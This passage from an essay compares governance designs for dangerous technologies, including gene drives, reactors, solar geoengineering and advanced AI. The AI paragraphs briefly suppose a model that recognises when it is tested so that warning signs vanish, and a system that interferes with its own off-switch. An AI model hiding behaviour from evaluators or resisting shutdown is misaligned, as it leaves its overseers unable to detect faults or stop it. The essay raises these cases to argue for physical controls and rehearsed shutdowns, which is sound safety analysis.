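| Does stopping restore safety? | No, because the harm persists or spreads | Yes | No, and nobody can promise to continue |
| Is the goal agreed? | Yes | No, but people can renegotiate | No, and the first choice is final |

An answer in the last column outweighs several good ones, so the answers should not be added up. A technology with a known mechanism, few actors and an agreed goal may look safe to govern by adjusting the rules over time, but if its first failure spreads by itself, any adjustment will come too late.

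The question of whether stopping a technology ends its danger is the easiest to overlook. Engineers can usually end the danger from a faulty machine by switching it off. Grieger, Wiener and Kuzma (2024) explain in *Improving risk governance strategies via learning* that a gene drive is different. It is a genetic change that an animal passes on to nearly all of its offspring instead of half of them, so it can spread through a wild population from a single release. Scientists might use one to suppress mosquitoes that carry malaria. If it had unexpected effects, it would not help to stop producing the mosquitoes. Researchers are working on versions that die out or stay within one area, and on second drives that would reverse the first, but nobody had tested a gene drive in the wild when the article appeared. Another technology, aerosol injection, becomes more dangerous when people stop using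 it.

### Five technologies compared

| Question | Reactors | Waste repositories | Mirror bacteria | Aerosol injection | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism known? | Largely | Largely | Disputed | Cooling yes, side effects partly | Partly |
| Small failures warn? | Yes | Until closure | No | Disputed | Disputed |
| Actors | Few | Few | Few at present | Few could start, all are affected | Disputed |
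| Harm slower than response? | Disputed | Yes, while people monitor it | No | Disputed | Disputed |
| Stopping restores safety? | Not immediately | Until closure | Not after release | Only if the cooling is slight | Disputed |
| Goal agreed? | On safety, not on use | On safety, less on the site | Largely | No | Only on a minimum |
| Best fit | Guarantee for each plant, revision across the industry | Revision in stages, then a guarantee | Ban | Revision at most, and only for slight cooling | Mixed design, while people can still stop it |

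The disputed entry for reactors depends on whether one considers a single accident or the whole industry. Fuel can melt within hours, too fast for a regulator to respond, so each plant needs automatic protection that has been verified beforehand. But an accident at one plant leaves the others intact, and their operators have years to learn from it. A reactor also isn't safe as soon as it is shut down, because the fuel still produces about 6% of its full heat just after shutdown and around 0.5% a day later. At Fukushima, the operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then disabled their cooling and three cores melted.

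Repositories change from revision to a guarantee when workers seal them, because removing the waste then becomes much harder.

Some biologists dispute how mirror bacteria would cause harm because they doubt that the organism would survive outside a laboratory. But the number of laboratories that could attempt the work matters more. Few could today, so a ban is easier to enforce now than once the methods are cheap. The American funding rule is a start, though Huxiu reports that no government has yet outlawed the research.

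Nearly every entry for advanced AI is disputed, partly because the term covers such different systems. A system that gives bad tax advice does limited harm, and its developer can correct the system. The table's entries cover only systems that could cause a disaster, either on their own or when used by a malicious person.

AI systems do show warning signs, and OpenAI has withheld a model because of them. But if a more capable model learned to recognise when it was being tested, those signs would disappear just when people needed them. Few companies can build the most capable models, but many people can run a model once its developer has published it. Whether people could respond in time depends on the harm. A gradual loss of jobs leaves years for correction, while an attack by a system that copies itself might leave hours.

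Stopping an AI model is easy while it runs only on its developer's computers. It becomes much harder once copies exist elsewhere, or once hospitals and power companies cannot work without the system. Almost everyone wants humanity to survive and stay in control, but agreement on this minimum goal leaves most questions about how people should use AI open.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". These conditions address two of the six questions, since the first requires knowledge of the mechanism and the second requires an agreed goal. Both are reasonable when a failure might be irreversible, but the ban would work only if every developer able to build such a system obeyed it.

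### Cooling the planet with aerosols

Stratospheric aerosol injection would use aircraft to spray reflective particles, or gases that form them, about 20 kilometres above the ground. The particles would reflect around 1% of incoming sunlight and cool the Earth as a large volcanic eruption does. The method would act within years and cost little compared with other ways of limiting warming. In *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, Parker and Irvine (2018) assume that a very large programme would cost $50 billion for equipment and $12.5 billion a year to run. Spraying could also change rainfall, damage the ozone layer and harm some regions while helping others.

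Particles released into the stratosphere by aircraft would offset the warming from greenhouse gases without removing the gases. The particles fall out within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them. If the flights stopped, most of the offset warming would return quickly, giving plants, animals and farmers much less time to adapt than if the programme had never begun. Climate scientists call this rapid warming a "termination shock".

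Parker and Irvine point out that a shock requires a large amount of hidden warming, a sudden stop and a long interruption. They use climate models to estimate how much hidden warming is too much. About half of the eventual warming appears within ten years of a sudden change, so if people can tolerate an extra 0.2°C in a decade, the programme can hide up to 0.4°C and still stop at any time. Under the same limit, a larger programme should take fifty years to phase out each degree of cooling.

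| Warming hidden | Extra warming in the decade after a sudden stop | Time for a gradual phase-out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4°C | 0.2°C | 20 years |
| 1°C | 0.5°C | 50 years |
| 2°C | 1°C | 100 years |

These figures exclude any warming from new emissions. If greenhouse gases were still adding 0.2°C a decade, they would use up the whole allowance, so a programme without deep cuts in emissions has no safe way to end. Parson mentions the fear that the prospect of cheap cooling will weaken support for those cuts.

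Parker and Irvine still think a termination shock is much less likely than most commentators assume. If the flights stopped, governments would have at least several months to resume them before temperatures rose much. A large programme would need hundreds of aircraft, probably at many airfields, so an attacker could hardly destroy them all, though a cyberattack might disable them all at once. Governments could keep spare equipment. If several powerful countries were each able to continue the programme, no single country could end it, and all of them would have a strong reason to keep it going.

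Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming*, reply that these protections could all fail together, as the DC-10's three hydraulic systems did. A nuclear war or an extreme solar storm might destroy both the main fleet and the spare aircraft, along with the power and communications they depend on. Governments would be trying to feed people and might not deal with the climate for years. Sudden warming would then make it much harder to recover from a disaster that people might otherwise have survived.

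This danger accumulates over time. A programme that masked 2°C of warming and then faded out over a century would be masking more than the 0.4°C limit for the first 80 years. Tang and Kemp cite estimates of the chance of an extreme solar storm that range from 0.46% to 20.3% per decade, or about 4% to 84% over 80 years. That range is too wide to support a guarantee, and it leaves out wars, pandemics and the uncertainty about how many such storms would keep the aircraft grounded.

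Parker and Irvine have the better argument about terrorists, local disasters and changes of government, since backups protect well against these. Tang and Kemp are more convincing about global catastrophes. They also doubt that governments would always act on their obvious interests. As an example, they point out that nobody produced three billion more COVID-19 vaccine doses in time, although the doses would have been worth far more than they cost. But they accept that a small, well-coordinated programme would carry negligible risk. The dispute continues, and in June 2026 four climate scientists warned about the planetary risks of geoengineering in *‘Termination shock’*, an article in the Guardian.

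Adaptive governance suits the programme only below the 0.4°C limit, where governments could start slowly, watch for harm to rainfall or the ozone layer, and stop if they found any. Small failures would give some warning, though natural variation in the weather might hide them, and the worst effects might appear only at higher doses. Above the limit, stopping is also dangerous, so governments could no longer rely on changing course to limit harm. The programme would need a guarantee, which nobody can give, that someone will keep the aircraft flying through every crisis for decades or centuries.

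If governments used aerosols to cancel warming of 0.2°C a decade, they would reach the limit after twenty years. They would then have to let temperatures rise again or accept a programme they could not safely end. Each further tenth of a degree would look like a small step, as each new boat did in the fisheries, and fossil fuel companies would have a reason to ask for it. A trigger at 0.3°C might help, but only if governments had agreed beforehand who could enforce it. They have no agreed goal, because countries would want different temperatures and suffer different side effects. One rich country could also begin alone.

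Severe warming could also be irreversible, so none of this shows that the world is safer without aerosols. Tang and Kemp think it is not yet possible to say whether the world would be safer with or without them. But the countries most likely to want a large programme would be facing extreme heat and a breakdown of cooperation, the worst conditions for running one.

### A guaranteed core with revisable rules

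Parson recommends regulating dangerous technologies earlier and on weaker evidence than governments do now, provided that governments can tighten or loosen the controls as they learn. But where harm would be irreversible, people should not experiment with the rules that protect their ability to learn and correct mistakes. A mixed design guarantees a few such rules, such as no release of an organism and no loss of the power to stop, and leaves everything else open to revision.

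The Asilomar scientists more or less combined a fixed safeguard with rules they could adapt. They insisted on containment but changed the level required for each kind of experiment as they learned more. Reactor regulators likewise require verified systems for shutdown, cooling and containment, but revise training and operating rules after every serious incident. In terms of viability theory, the fixed safeguards keep a system in a viable state, and people may try whatever they like within that limit.

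A small core of safety requirements is easier to guarantee than the safety of a whole technology. "The organism must not leave this building" is a short specification that outsiders can understand, and engineers can test filters and doors against it. Nobody has to predict what every future experiment will discover. People who disagree about the benefits of the research can also agree on this core while they keep arguing about the rest, since all of them lose if the organism escapes.

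The protection is weaker if the same event can defeat both the ordinary rules and the core. Suppose the rules let a dangerous event through once in ten years, and the core then fails once in 1,000 times. If the failures are independent, disaster occurs about once in 10,000 years. If one in fifty of the dangerous events also disables the core, disaster occurs about once in 480 years. Advanced AI is likely to pose this problem, because a system capable enough to get round its developer's ordinary rules may also be capable enough to interfere with the means of switching it off. The core should therefore rely on something the system cannot reach, such as a physical control over its power supply, and the developer should assume that the system will look for a way round it.

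Mixed designs also fail when people cannot tell in advance which activities threaten the core. In 2001, Australian researchers who were trying to make mice infertile reported that they had accidentally created a mousepox virus able to kill mice that should have been immune. The American policy would require scientists to stop and report such a result, but the virus would already exist. Containment would protect people only if it were already strict enough for a danger nobody expected, and requiring such strict containment makes harmless experiments more expensive.

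A laboratory may keep a virus perfectly contained but publish the method for making it, which nobody can then withdraw. The American policy calls on scientists and journals to take care over publication, but it does not generally prohibit purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents on a computer. A core that covered only physical release would not stop dangerous methods from spreading, but one that covered all dangerous knowledge would need a far longer specification and would restrict a great deal of useful science.

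Finally, people can retain the formal power to stop a technology after they have become unable to use that power. This happens with aerosol injection when it masks too much warming, and with an AI system when too many essential services depend on it. Regulators could guard against this by limiting dependence from the start and regularly rehearsing a shutdown with working substitutes in place. Hospitals already test their emergency generators this way. If a rehearsal showed that people could no longer manage without the system, its operators would have to reduce that dependence before expanding its use.
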